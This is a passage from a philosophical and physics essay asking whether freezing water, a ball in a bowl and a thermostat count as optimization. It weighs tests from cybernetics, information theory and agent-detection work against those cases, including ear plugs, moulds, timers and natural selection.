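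The shared tiles occupy different places in each shape. Suppose the solution has extra copies of a dozen tiles that sit next to one another in A but lie far apart in H and M. A small cluster of A can then form mostly from abundant tiles, which lowers the barrier to nucleating A but not H or M. Once A starts to grow, it uses up tiles that the other shapes also need, so a small early advantage becomes a large one. In a first test with 37 such patterns, about half gave reliable results. The others were unselective or grew poorly, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

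They then used the same tiles to classify pictures of 30 by 30 pixels. Each pixel corresponded to one tile, and a brighter pixel meant a higher concentration of that tile. A computer searched for an assignment of pixels to tiles that would make each of 18 arbitrary pictures produce its intended shape, with six pictures per shape. The researchers mixed the tiles for each picture and cooled the solution from 48 °C to 45 °C over 150 hours. The correct shape was the most common in all 18 cases, and selectivity exceeded 80 per cent in 13.

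The tiles also recognized pictures with random speckles, and all but one of those with a part covered up. They did worse with new handwriting, recognizing three of six digits.

This experiment is hard to exclude under the definition of sensing given earlier. Which cluster forms first depends on the concentrations, and that cluster then determines which shape the remaining shared tiles join. If the three groups of pictures are equally likely, the winning shape provides log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information about the mixture.

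That information accounts for very little of the entropy that assembly removes. In the equal mixture, at 60 nanomoles per litre, there are about 2.8 × 10⁻²⁰ cubic metres of solution per tile. If a tile can move within about a cubic nanometre after attaching, it has lost about 25 bits of positional entropy. An average shape has 485 tiles, so each copy loses about 12,000 bits, and a test tube contains an enormous number of copies. Nearly all of this loss would also occur if the tiles assembled into the wrong shape.

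Pure water has one kind of molecule and, at atmospheric pressure, normally freezes into one kind of crystal, so the type of crystal carries no information about the liquid's composition. Evans and colleagues argue that reading the boundaries between phases as decisions is fruitful for a system with 917 concentrations, but not for one with only a few variables. This suggests that the two cases differ in degree, in how many alternatives nucleation can select and how many features of the solution affect the result.

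A chemical system can also regulate a crystal's growth from outside. As a crystal grows, it uses up the free units around it, which changes the conditions for further growth. Living cells compensate with reactions that supply more units. Schaffter, Scalise and colleagues studied this kind of regulation with DNA nanotubes in *Feedback regulation of crystal growth by buffering monomer concentration* (2020). Reactions whose output depends on the supply of free units are a better candidate for a controller than anything in a freezing tray.

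### What a measurement on ice would have to show

The most promising candidate for a sensor in freezing water is the surface of the growing crystal, because its shape affects where the next molecule sticks. Testing this would require defining which molecules belong to the surface and which to the liquid, then following both in many runs. In *Multipartite information flow for multiple Maxwell demons*, Horowitz (2015) extended the theory of information flow from two parts to many and found that only a part's neighbours can influence its thermodynamics, so it would be enough to follow the molecules that interact directly with the surface.

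The surface would be sensing only if it gained information about molecules that have not yet attached, and its later effect on those same molecules used that information up. Mutual information between the surface and the liquid would not be enough to show this. When a molecule attaches, it leaves the liquid and joins the surface in a single event, which changes both parts at once, as with the swapped bits. The investigator would therefore need to describe the process in finer detail before assigning the information to either part.

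The size of the information flow also matters, because a part can't have more information about something than its own entropy. If the surface next to an arriving molecule has two equally likely forms, it can supply at most 1 bit about that molecule. Even if the surface used that information perfectly, it could not account for an entropy loss of 3.8 bits per molecule.

Measurements of heat can't rule out a smaller flow of information. Water that freezes at −5 °C could gain information about some other part of the system, but at most its surplus of 0.07 bits per molecule, according to Horowitz and Esposito's inequality. For 18 grams of water, that limit is 4 × 10²² bits, far more than any thermostat handles.

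Information already present in the air about the water is easier to dismiss as an explanation. Sagawa and Ueda note that in large systems the correlation between two parts normally becomes negligible compared with their entropies. Molecules near the water's surface may be correlated with the air just above them, but these correlations grow with the area of the tray, while the water's entropy loss grows with the volume of water.

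A clear statistical link between the surface and the liquid could arise without sensing. For example, a gust of cold air cools both, so the temperature of one predicts the temperature of the other even if neither affects the other. An investigator who only watches the tray may be unable to tell such a common cause from sensing.

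## Disturbing the process and intervening on it

An investigator can tell sensing from a common cause by disturbing the water. If the investigator warms the ice with a lamp and the liquid then responds, a gust of cold air can't be the whole explanation. Some accounts of goal-directed behaviour rely entirely on disturbances like this, looking at how a process responds to a change without counting the bits of entropy it removes. A ball that settles at the bottom of a bowl has long been the counterexample to these accounts, as freezing water is to measures of optimization based on entropy.

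### The ball and the feedback loop

Suppose a ball is equally likely to start anywhere along a 20-centimetre curved track, and friction brings it to rest within a tenth of a millimetre of the lowest point. Its possible positions now span a thousandth of the original range, so the entropy of its position has fallen by about 10 bits. The energy it lost has warmed the track and the air. If someone pushes the ball to either side, it rolls back.

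Philosophers traditionally recognized goal-directed behaviour by whether a system reaches the same end from many starting points and keeps returning to it after disturbances. The ball does both, yet few people would say that it has a goal.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) looked to negative feedback for the difference. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as acting to narrow the gap between the present state and a goal.

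Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires signals from the goal to correct it while it is under way. A machine that someone has aimed at a lamp may hit the lamp without responding to light. It gets no such signals, so in the terms used earlier it follows a blind policy.

The essay drew published replies from philosophers, including Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. One difficulty for the proposal is deciding what counts as a signal. Suppose the bowl is full of syrup, so that the ball creeps towards the bottom at a speed proportional to its distance x from it. Then

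dx/dt = −x/τ,

where τ is a constant time. Now suppose a unit heats or cools a room in proportion to how far the temperature is from its set point. If x stands for that temperature difference, it obeys the same equation. A record of x over time therefore can't show which of the two systems contains a sensor.

If a signal is any influence that depends on the distance from the goal, the slope under the ball provides one. The ball has no signal if signals must travel through a separate part, as they do from a thermometer to a heater, but then only the requirement for a separate part excludes the ball.

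### Making the variables independent

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff described the pattern without mentioning signals and called it directive correlation. In directive correlation, an earlier event affects both a system's response and its circumstances, and the two match in a way that produces a certain result.

Consider a gun that follows an aircraft. The aircraft takes some course c, which determines both its later position e(c) and, through the tracking equipment, the gun's aim r(c). The shell hits only if aim and position match. The response is directively correlated with the circumstances if

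r(c) and e(c) together lead to a hit for every course c in some range,

while mismatched pairs, such as the aim for one course and the position for another, lead to a miss. With eight equally likely courses that lead to eight different positions, the aim and the position have 3 bits of mutual information.

The ball fits this pattern too. A push to the left moves it left and produces a force to the right, and a push to the right does the reverse. Each of these pairings brings the ball back to the bottom, whereas a displacement to the left paired with a force to the left would send it over the rim.

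Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, added a condition to exclude such cases. He argued that the variables that compensate for each other in a goal-directed system must be independent. At any one moment, the laws of nature must allow the value of one to occur with any value of the other within some range.

Suppose the ball weighs 10 grams and the bowl has a radius of curvature of 20 centimetres. At 2 centimetres from the bottom, gravity pushes the ball back with a force of about 0.01 newtons. No other force is possible at that position, so displacement and restoring force are not independent. In a heated house, by contrast, the heater can be either on or off when a room is cold. It comes on in response to the cold only because someone has installed a thermostat.

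But the force on the ball also depends on an arrangement, the shape of the bowl. On a flat table, there is no restoring force on a displaced ball. With the bowl's shape held fixed, displacement determines the force, just as temperature determines whether the heater runs when the thermostat's wiring is held fixed. A defender of Nagel could reply that the thermostat is a separate part, which can break while the room and the heater stay the same. This reply would also make a door with a closing spring goal-directed, because the spring is a separate part too, and when it is unhooked the door can stand open at any angle without any pull.

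Whether a system satisfies Nagel's condition also depends on which variables one picks. The ball satisfies it if the variables are position and velocity. These are independent, since a ball at any point can be moving at any speed in either direction, and they compensate for each other, because a displaced ball soon picks up a velocity towards the bottom. A simple thermostat can fail the condition. Many contain a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and the strip's temperature and bend are not independent, because the temperature determines the bend just as the ball's displacement determines the force on it.

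Ice can satisfy the condition with quite natural variables. Suppose a frozen river receives 50 watts per square metre from the moving water below, and the air is at −10 °C. Thicker ice conducts heat upward more slowly, and at about 44 centimetres it passes on exactly what it receives. If the heat from below doubles, the ice thins until it conducts twice as much, and settles at 22 centimetres. If it didn't conduct more heat as it thinned, it would all melt in about a month. The ice adjusts without anything in the river measuring the heat flowing into it or out of it. These two flows are independent at any one moment, because the thickness takes weeks to adjust.

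### Recovery from disturbance

Alex Flint proposed the whole-system definition that Filan thought handled his Go example better. An optimizing system, in Flint's sense, has three features:

- It can start from any configuration in a broad set, the basin of attraction.
- From there, it tends to move towards a smaller set of target configurations.
- It still does so if something disturbs it on the way.

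Flint accepts that a ball in a valley qualifies, though as a weak case. Billiard balls rolling around a table do not qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water does not qualify either, because the water started inside and a drop placed outside has no tendency to return.

To apply the definition to ice, suppose a crystal hangs in water at −5 °C, and someone uses a warm needle to melt one cubic millimetre off a corner, which takes about 0.3 joules. When the needle is gone, the corner refreezes, and the new ice continues the old lattice. The 0.3 joules pass into the nearby water, where about 15 cubic millimetres could absorb them by warming to 0 °C.

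The target has to be something like "this region contains ice with the seed's orientation". It can't be the crystal's original outline, because the crystal keeps growing past it, often with branches. Given that target, the crystal recovers from the loss of a corner, an edge or most of its bulk. It does not recover if the needle leaves a fragment below the critical radius, about 11 nanometres at −5 °C, because the fragment disappears and the orientation is lost with it.

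By Flint's definition, then, freezing in undercooled water is optimization. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree and measures it partly by robustness, the number and size of the disturbances that a system can overcome. A valley with a robot that pushes the ball over barriers is more robust than the valley alone. Similarly, a tray of ice outdoors thaws if the weather turns mild, but one in a kitchen freezer stays frozen when the kitchen gets warmer because the compressor runs for longer.

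Another of Flint's measures is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot move the ball somewhere else, while no such change redirects a ball rolling downhill. The measure does not exclude ice, because a growing crystal copies the orientation of its nucleus. Turning the few thousand molecules in the nucleus by ten degrees redirects the whole crystal, so by this measure freezing is much closer to the robot than to the ball.

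The definition also depends on how one describes the configurations. If the ball may start with any spin and friction always stops it, including the spin in the description makes the basin of attraction broader relative to the target. The ball then looks like a stronger optimizer, although it behaves as before.

### Free energy as a goal

Every process that settles down can be said to minimize some quantity, so it is hard to rule such processes out by requiring a goal as well as recovery.

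For the ball in syrup, this quantity is its height. For water at a fixed temperature and pressure, it is free energy, which falls by about 0.006 joules when the melted corner refreezes at −5 °C. For a driven process such as convection, the relative entropy to the steady state can serve the same purpose.

Even processes without a useful free energy can have a quantity that they minimize. Suppose a system reaches its final state from every starting state, and let V(x) be the time it still needs from state x. As the system moves, V falls by one second every second until it reaches zero. In this sense, even billiard balls minimize the time until they stop. We can always define V after the fact, so its existence can't distinguish thermostats from anything else that comes to rest.

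Nagel made a related point, described in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, in reply to people who thought that explanations in terms of goals were special to living things. He pointed out that classical mechanics also allows goal-directed language, because it can be formulated with extremum principles. These identify a system's actual behaviour as the one that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible, or at least stationary. For example, a soap film stretched across a wire loop takes the shape with the least area.

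If the air warms from −5 °C to +5 °C, the ice melts. The water then counts as failing if we had given it the goal of becoming ice, but as still succeeding if we had given it the goal of minimizing free energy, because liquid now has the lower free energy. A goal that fits whatever happens adds nothing to the ordinary thermodynamic description of the water, so we need an independent reason to assign one goal rather than another. Two more recent tests are meant to provide that reason by intervening on the process.

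### Scrambling the link with the surroundings

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) take continued existence as the goal and ask whether a system's information about its surroundings helps it persist.

Their method is to swap systems between surroundings. If someone moves rocks from field to field, about as many crumble to dust within a year as before. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air are just as likely to survive the next hour. But birds that have stored food for the winter will starve more often in an unfamiliar forest, because their memories no longer match where the food is.

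Formally, let X be the system and Y its surroundings, with some joint distribution at the start. The scrambled version keeps the two separate distributions but makes X and Y independent:

p(x₀, y₀) is replaced by p(x₀) p(y₀).

Both versions then run under the same dynamics for a time τ. As a measure of how well the system persists, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use its negative entropy, so the value of the information is

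ΔV = H(Xτ after scrambling) − H(Xτ without scrambling).

In their simulated example, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows which. It can eat food in its own place or either adjacent one, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or within reach. That takes 1.37 of its 2.32 bits of information. Scrambling all of its information raises its entropy after five steps by about 22 bits, because an agent that goes too long without eating enters a high-entropy "death" state.

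The value is zero for trays of water on the same frosty night, because the growing crystals grow just as well if someone swaps them between trays. It is also zero for a convection cell moved to another apparatus with the same plate temperatures. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe convection cells as passive structures that emerge whenever the conditions are right, unlike organisms, which observe their surroundings and respond.

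The thermostat's result depends on where one draws the boundary. If the system is the room at dusk from the earlier example, and its surroundings are the thermostat and heater, then scrambling the thermostat and heater after the thermostat has taken its reading has the same effect as playing back a random recording of the heater's schedule. The entropy of the room's final state rises from zero to 1.5 bits, so the value of the information is 1.5 bits.

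If the system is the thermostat itself, the value is zero, because a thermostat in the wrong house doesn't fall apart. It controls the state of the room but does nothing to preserve itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a similar arrangement, an artificial pancreas, which uses its measurements of a person's blood sugar to deliver the insulin that keeps the person alive.

The starting distribution also matters. Suppose a collector keeps many ice swans in a freezer and equally many glass swans in a warm room. If someone scrambles the collection, half of the ice swans, or a quarter of all the swans, end up in the warm room and melt. A one-kilogram ice swan gains about 1.3 × 10²⁶ bits of entropy when it melts. The information therefore has an enormous value by this formula, even though the collector created the correlation and no swan sensed anything.

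Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define a version for information that a system acquires as it goes along. It scrambles the transfer entropy,

I(Yₜ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ),

which is the information that the surroundings supply about the system's next state beyond what its present state already supplies. This version gives the right answer for the swans. All the ice swans were in the cold to begin with, so knowing that a swan is made of ice is enough to predict that it will stay frozen. The transfer entropy is zero, and there is nothing to scramble.

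The scientist still has to choose the measure of persistence, the boundary, the length of time and the starting distribution. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that one could choose the last three more objectively by finding the values that maximise the measured information. For stored information, this would probably favour collections like the swans.

Negative entropy is also an awkward measure of survival. Suppose scrambling sends some of the birds to a place so cold that they die and freeze solid. A frozen body has less entropy than a living one, so the dead birds score higher on this measure. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy without being able to maintain itself. They consider instead using the probability that the system is in a state where it can maintain itself, but then someone has to specify those states, which is very hard even when the system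 is a bacterium.

The test faces a further obstacle on the surface of a growing crystal, the most promising candidate for a sensor in freezing water. Scrambling would pair the surface from one tray with the nearby liquid from another. Many molecules would then overlap, adding a great deal of energy that could melt the ice. An experimenter couldn't tell whether the lost information or the added energy had damaged the crystal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert warn that their method ignores such energy changes and that this may not always be justified.

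### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, change the effects of the action rather than the information. On their account, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

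In one of their examples, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. It gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it chooses right and 30 per cent if it chooses left. If someone then starts putting the cheese on the left most of the time, the mouse will switch to choosing left once it has had enough trials to discover the change.

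To state the test, Kenton and colleagues give every variable in a causal model a second variable, its mechanism, which sets how the first depends on its causes. Let D be the mouse's choice and U whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism D̃ is the mouse's rule for choosing, and Ũ includes where the cheese usually is. The experimenter holds all the other mechanisms fixed, sets Ũ to two different values u and u′, and checks whether

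P(D̃ | do(Ũ = u)) ≠ P(D̃ | do(Ũ = u′)),

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value. The response must also disappear when D no longer affects anything, since the mouse should then have no reason to choose differently.

A further check separates the mouse's goal from things that only help the mouse reach it. The mouse also responds to changes in how slippery the floor is, but only if its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Its response to the cheese doesn't depend on any later effect, so the procedure labels the cheese as the goal.

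A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. But designers who had known about the cooler would have wired the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it. They apply the same reasoning to software that learns by trial and error, because the training process adapts when the program's actions have different effects, but the finished program generally does not.

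Including the creation process makes the test easier to pass. The rock by itself is not an agent. But if a plumber chose it to block the pipe, the rock and the plumber together are an agent, because the plumber would have chosen a larger rock for a wider pipe. Ice outdoors has no designer who could be included in the same way.

Suppose that ice in a tray trips a switch, which turns on a lamp until the ice has melted. As long as the cold lasts, the water will keep refreezing, as readily the hundredth time as the first, even though freezing now leads to melting. A mouse that lost its cheese every time it turned right would learn to turn left. So far, the test gives the expected result for ice.

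With other variables, however, even the ball in the bowl passes. Let D be the place where the ball comes to rest, and U its height there. The mechanism Ũ is the shape of the bowl, which determines the height at each place. If someone moves the lowest point to the left, the ball comes to rest further left, so D̃ responds to Ũ. If someone flattens the bowl, so that position no longer affects height, raising or lowering the whole surface doesn't change where the ball rests. The ball therefore meets both conditions, and the procedure labels it an agent whose goal is to be low.

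Water passes the test in the same way if D is whether it settles as ice or liquid and U is its free energy. Pure water freezes at −5 °C, but dissolving about 8 per cent of salt by weight gives the liquid the lower free energy, so the water stays liquid. Water again ends up with a free-energy goal, this time as the result of an experiment.

Kenton and colleagues note that their procedure may produce false positives unless certain assumptions hold. One assumption is that only the mechanisms of decisions respond to other mechanisms in this way. That excludes the ball only if we already know that its resting place isn't a decision.

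A more detailed description also removes the false positive. If the model includes the slope under the ball at each moment, changing the shape of the bowl changes the slopes, but the ball still follows the same rule of accelerating downhill. But a sufficiently detailed model of the mouse would contain only nerve cells, which also follow fixed rules if the model treats what the mouse has learned as part of their state. The method would then no longer identify the mouse as an agent either. Kenton and colleagues accept that the level of detail can affect whether their method finds an agent.

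Leaving out variables can also change the result. If the model omits the mouse's choice but includes its position, the procedure labels the position as the decision. Kenton and colleagues conclude that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame used to model the system. They recommend using variables that people can clearly measure and set. This rules out some poor choices, but the ball's resting place and height easily meet the requirement.

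*Measuring Goal-Directedness (2024)* objects to the mechanism variables because the procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only when the model includes them, although the models with and without them are essentially the same. The paper favors a continuous measure of goal-directedness over classifying systems as agents or non-agents.

A negative result is also hard to interpret, because a system can't respond until it has found out that its actions have new effects. A mouse that gets only one trial after the cheese moves will go the wrong way. An experimenter who sees no response must therefore decide how many trials would have been enough. This is a minor problem for freezing water, which has no known way to carry the result of one trial over to the next.

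### Four systems under the tests

In the table, "passes" means the system meets the condition. The thermostat includes the heater and the room unless otherwise noted in the entry.

| Test | Ball in a bowl | Ice in undercooled water | Convection cell | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals from the goal correct the behaviour | Only if the push of the slope counts as a signal | Only if the bonds at the surface count as a signal | Only if buoyancy counts as a signal | Passes |
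| Independent variables compensate for each other | Fails for displacement and force, passes for position and velocity | Passes for the heat flowing into and out of river ice | Depends on the variables | Passes for temperature and heater, fails for the metal strip's temperature and bend |
| Recovery towards a small target set | Passes | Passes while a large enough seed remains | Passes if rolls re-form after random stirring | Passes |
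| Scrambling the link with the surroundings | Zero between identical bowls | Zero between equally cold trays | Zero between identical sets of plates | 1.5 bits for the room, zero for the thermostat alone |
| Changing what the action does | Fails for motion at each moment, passes for resting place and height | Fails with the switch and lamp, passes for phase and free energy | Fails for motion at each moment | Fails alone, passes with its designers |

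## Checking what a sensing requirement leaves out

A simple way to exclude ice and convection cells is to count a process as optimization only if a controller senses the system and acts on what it has sensed. A thermostat meets this requirement, while no one has found anything in a tray of freezing water that does. But the requirement also excludes ear plugs, tortoise shells, casting moulds and timers. Each keeps some outcome within a narrow range, and most people would say something had optimized its design.

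### Ear plugs and tortoise shells

Suppose the noise outside a bedroom is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 decibels, and the sleeper hears nothing at 0 decibels or below. The noise has eight possible levels, so its entropy is 3 bits. Foam ear plugs that cut every sound by 40 decibels silence the four quietest noises and leave four fainter sounds that the sleeper can still tell apart. The entropy of what the sleeper hears is 2 bits, so the plugs have removed 1 bit without responding to the noise.

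Noise-cancelling headphones pick up incoming sound with a microphone and play the opposite wave through a loudspeaker, so that the two cancel. Suppose their padding blocks as much sound as the foam. The electronics can then stay idle for the four quietest noises but must respond differently to each of the other four. Their response carries 2 bits of information about the noise and removes the 2 bits of entropy that the padding left.

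Both devices exactly reach the lower bound on H(E) given by the extended law of requisite variety, H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K, where D is now the noise, R the response of the electronics, E what the sleeper hears, and K the buffering by foam or padding. The bound is 3 + 0 − 2 − 1 = 0 bits for the headphones and 3 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 2 bits for the ear plugs, which have no response to vary.

The buffering term goes back to Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He let each outcome occur k times under the same response and showed that the smallest possible variety of outcomes then falls by a further log k. His derivation already contains the term H(R|D), which *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* credits to Aulin.

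*The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that buffering reduces variety spontaneously, so Ashby's summary of his law, that only variety can destroy variety, is false in general. Frost also belongs under K in the formula, along with the ear plugs.

Builders can use buffering in place of some sensing. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* gives the wall of a heated room as an example of a buffer. The thermostat in a well-insulated house has less to correct. If a measure counts only sensing, improving the walls lowers the house's score, even though the rooms stay at least as comfortable.

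Ashby contrasted the tortoise's shell with a fencer who wears no armour and relies on parrying. The fencer has to watch the opponent, while the shell blocks bites and blows without detecting them. He nevertheless thought the two defences fundamentally the same, because both stop the variety of the attacks from reaching the tissues inside. He judged regulators by their results. Offered two water baths, he would buy the one from whose temperature record he could learn least about what had disturbed it. By that standard, a thick enough shell is as good a regulator as a skilful fencer.

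A shell may also carry information from before the attack. Suppose one island has a predator with powerful jaws and another has none. Growing a thick shell takes food, so after many generations the tortoises on the first island have thick shells and those on the second have thin ones. If a tortoise is equally likely to come from either island, its shell thickness carries 1 bit of information about whether its island has the predator. The shell senses nothing during a bite, but its thickness depends on earlier bites in the population's history.

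### Moulds

When a goldsmith pours molten gold into a mould, the gold loses about 1.6 bits of entropy per atom as it freezes, and it would do so in a mould of any shape. The gold also takes the shape of this particular mould, although nothing in the mould responds to where the gold was before. The sensing rule therefore doesn't count the pour as optimization, just as it doesn't count the formation of frost.

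The mould's maker did use information. Gold shrinks slightly as it cools, so if a trial casting comes out too small, the maker cuts the next mould a little larger. This feedback happens over several castings, so someone who watched only the last one would miss it.

The maker also chose the shape. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* suggests measuring a design by counting the bits the designer would need to send it to the workshop by telephone. One exercise is to calculate how much design goes into a penny stamp. The answer is about 50,000 bits if the stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each with one of ten intensities, but only 1.6 bits if the Queen picks it from three finished designs.

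Both answers are correct, because the amount depends on what else the stamp might have been. Ashby accepted that his measure can't quantify the design in a machine without reference to such alternatives. Crediting a mould with its maker's choices therefore requires another baseline, for the designs the maker might have chosen.

A mould can form without a maker. For example, sand can fill a crack in dried mud and harden into a ridge with the crack's outline. The ridge fits the crack as closely as a gold coin fits its mould, but no earlier stage involved choosing or correcting the outline.

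### Timers and other fixed programs

Suppose a house needs heat only from midnight to noon, and a timer runs the heater during exactly those hours. The timer has no thermometer. Yet someone who checked at random moments would find the heater on exactly when the house needed heat, so the heater's state and the need for heat have 1 bit of mutual information.

That bit comes from a common cause. The house warms and cools with the rotation of the Earth, and the clock keeps pace with it. Given the hour, the mutual information is zero. If a power cut stops the clock for six hours, the heater then runs from six in the morning to six in the evening, which is right half the time. The mutual information drops to zero and stays there until somebody resets the clock, whereas a thermostat would not need resetting.

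A person who sets a clock to the nearest minute supplies about 10.5 bits, and the heater can then keep the right hours for years. In a similar example from Ashby, a water bath needs its temperature corrected up or down 100 times a day. Each correction is a one-bit choice, which makes 36,500 bits a year. A person could make these choices by hand or build a thermostat, which takes, say, 1000 bits of selection.

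After one day, the builder has used 1000 bits to save 100. The two are equal after ten days, and after a year the thermostat has made about 36 times as many bits of correction as the builder used. Ashby called this amplification, and Aulin-Ahmavaara later used the idea in a theory of social classes in *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (1979). The extra bits come from the bath, because the thermostat measures its temperature. A timer gets no bits from the bath, so its schedule can match the coming disturbances only as far as somebody could foresee them.

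A program with fixed rules can still use sensing. A sorting program follows the same instructions every time, but it reads each list it sorts, so it is sighted with respect to that list. An introduction to Ashby's 1956 article on amplifying intelligence calls writing a program that makes selections "selection-amplification". This amplification works for the same reason the thermostat does.

Bacteria combine blind action with sensing. *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment although it can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, and calls its transitions blind. Each turn is random, but many bacteria turn less often while food is becoming more plentiful, which requires them to sense the food.

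### Natural selection

Natural selection is a more awkward case. Few people would deny that it optimizes, yet nothing needs to inspect a population and decide which members should live. Suppose half the beetles in every valley carry a gene for a natural antifreeze that takes extra food to make. Frost kills the beetles without the gene in cold valleys, while those with the gene starve in mild ones. After a few generations, each valley has only one type of beetle, and the entropy of a beetle's type, given its valley, has fallen from 1 bit to zero.

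If the climate is the controller and the beetles are the system, no sensing occurs. Like a sieve, the climate determines which beetles survive but never comes to depend on them.

By the time the next frost arrives, the beetles' genes already carry 1 bit of information about the climate. If the population is the controller, and it controls how frost affects the next generation, then it has sensed the climate, although no single beetle has. This record counts as sensing because it changes what the next frost does to the beetles. A record alone would not be enough, since a frozen puddle also shows that the air has been cold.

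We can also calculate an upper limit on the information that selection supplies. If one young beetle in eight survives to breed, selection supplies at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per generation, and less if many deaths are accidental. A thousand generations can therefore supply at most 3000 bits. This agrees with a rule in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that selection in stages never achieves more than the sum of the separate selections.

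### How far back to look

The table compares a single use of each thing with a longer period that includes how it came to exist.

| Case | Sensing during one use | Sensing or selection earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Ear plugs | None | Makers tested materials |
| Tortoise shell | None | Selection by earlier predators |
| Gold coin in a mould | None | Trial castings and the choice of a design |
| Sand in a mud crack | None | None |
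| Heater on a timer | None | Someone chose the hours and set the clock |
| Thermostat | Reads the temperature | Its designers' work |
| Antifreeze gene in beetles | None of the coming frost | Selection by earlier winters |
| Ice on a puddle | None | None |
| Ice cube in a kitchen freezer | Reads the air, not the water's molecules | The freezer's designers' work |

I think the longer period shows whether something has been optimized, while a single use shows whether it is optimizing now. A tortoise's shell is well adapted to bites but does no optimizing during one. Much of the discomfort about excluding the shell comes from confusing these two questions.

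The longer period also has problems. A piece of ice from a freezer tray and a piece from a puddle can be physically identical and differ only in their histories. And it is unclear where a history should start. On Ashby's account, a regulator exists either because it survived natural selection or because another regulator made it. A thermostat's history would then include the engineer who made it and the billions of years of selection that produced the engineer.

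That selection began with chemistry. Ashby argued that the lifeless Earth was close to equilibrium but unstable, because a single combination of molecules that copied itself could start a process that spread. If he is right, tracing the history back far enough leads to a process without any sensor, much like the growth of a crystal from its first nucleus. A rule that credits earlier stages therefore has to stop somewhere, and neither the entropy nor the information determines where.

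### Ashby's argument that every machine selects

The alternative is to keep entropy reduction as the measure and accept that crystals optimize a little. Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, gave a very general argument that supports this position, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes its main steps:

1. Systems in general go to equilibrium.
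2. Most of a system's states are not equilibria.
3. So a system that goes to equilibrium passes from a larger number of states to a smaller one.
4. In doing so it rejects some states, by leaving them, and keeps others, by staying in them. That is selection in an objective sense.

The tilted table slides a coin from any of eight cups to one of two, so it selects in this sense. Ashby concluded that any isolated system with fixed laws will develop "organisms" that are adapted to their "environments".

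The conclusion sounds less strange given what Ashby meant by adaptation. The forms that remain are those that resist disturbance, as ice does below 0 °C, because the others have gone. In the same paper, Ashby also denied that a system can change its own organization, by which he meant its laws. In his view, only the set of remaining states changes.

Step 1 is not true of machines in general. An exercise in Ashby's own book is to find how much selection it takes to rule out machines with a state of equilibrium, if every rule is possible at the start. A machine with n states has no equilibrium if each state leads to some other state, which is true of a fraction (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of all rules, or about 37 per cent for large n. These machines end up going round a cycle and never come to rest.

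*W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* proposes replacing "equilibrium" with "attractor", which covers any set of states that a system settles into, including a cycle. But it objects that some chaotic mechanical systems pass through nearly all their possible states and never settle. The laws of mechanics never take two different states to the same state, so an isolated physical system can't select among its exact states in Ashby's sense.

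Step 2 also fails for an ordinary isolated gas. Suppose a thousand molecules start in the left half of a box and spread out. In more than 99.8 per cent of the ways to distribute them between the halves, the left half holds between 450 and 550 molecules. Nearly every arrangement is therefore an equilibrium arrangement, and the gas passes from a small set of states to a much larger one, which is the reverse of step 3.

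The argument works better for the tray of water, which is not isolated. The water gives up heat, moves from liquid states to solid ones, and stays there. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* reports Heinz von Foerster's related argument that only an organism and its environment taken together organize themselves.

Freezing is selection in Ashby's sense, but we don't have to call it optimization or control. In *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) define self-organization as a spontaneous fall in entropy, and control as keeping to a goal by actively compensating for disturbances. By these definitions, freezing is self-organization rather than the kind of control a thermostat has over a room's temperature.

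### Is water running downhill a search?

Tim Tyler went further than Ashby. He argued in an online dispute that water flowing downhill is essentially an optimization process, and that when free energy dissipates, nature is optimizing the production of entropy.

One objection was that Tyler had taken something that happens anyway and explained it by giving it a function to maximize. Anyone can state the problem of finding the lowest point in a valley, and water may end up there, but that does not make its flow a search. The water may not even reach the lowest point. If a valley has one hollow 3 metres deep and another 5 metres deep, water that runs into the shallower one stays there.

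Another of Tyler's opponents admitted that the same complaint applies to natural selection. Biologists measure an organism's fitness by counting its surviving offspring, so they also infer the function from the results. Economists similarly infer what people want from what they choose. In both cases the function is still useful because it helps to predict what happens next. The function for water is well suited to prediction, since a surveyor can measure the height of the ground before any rain falls.

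The same opponent proposed that an optimization process must also be retargetable, meaning that its target can change while its mechanism stays the same. A change of climate redirects natural selection, and training can change what a person wants. It is harder to see how anyone could change what counts as downhill for a rolling ball, though he allowed that iron balls rolling over adjustable magnets might qualify.

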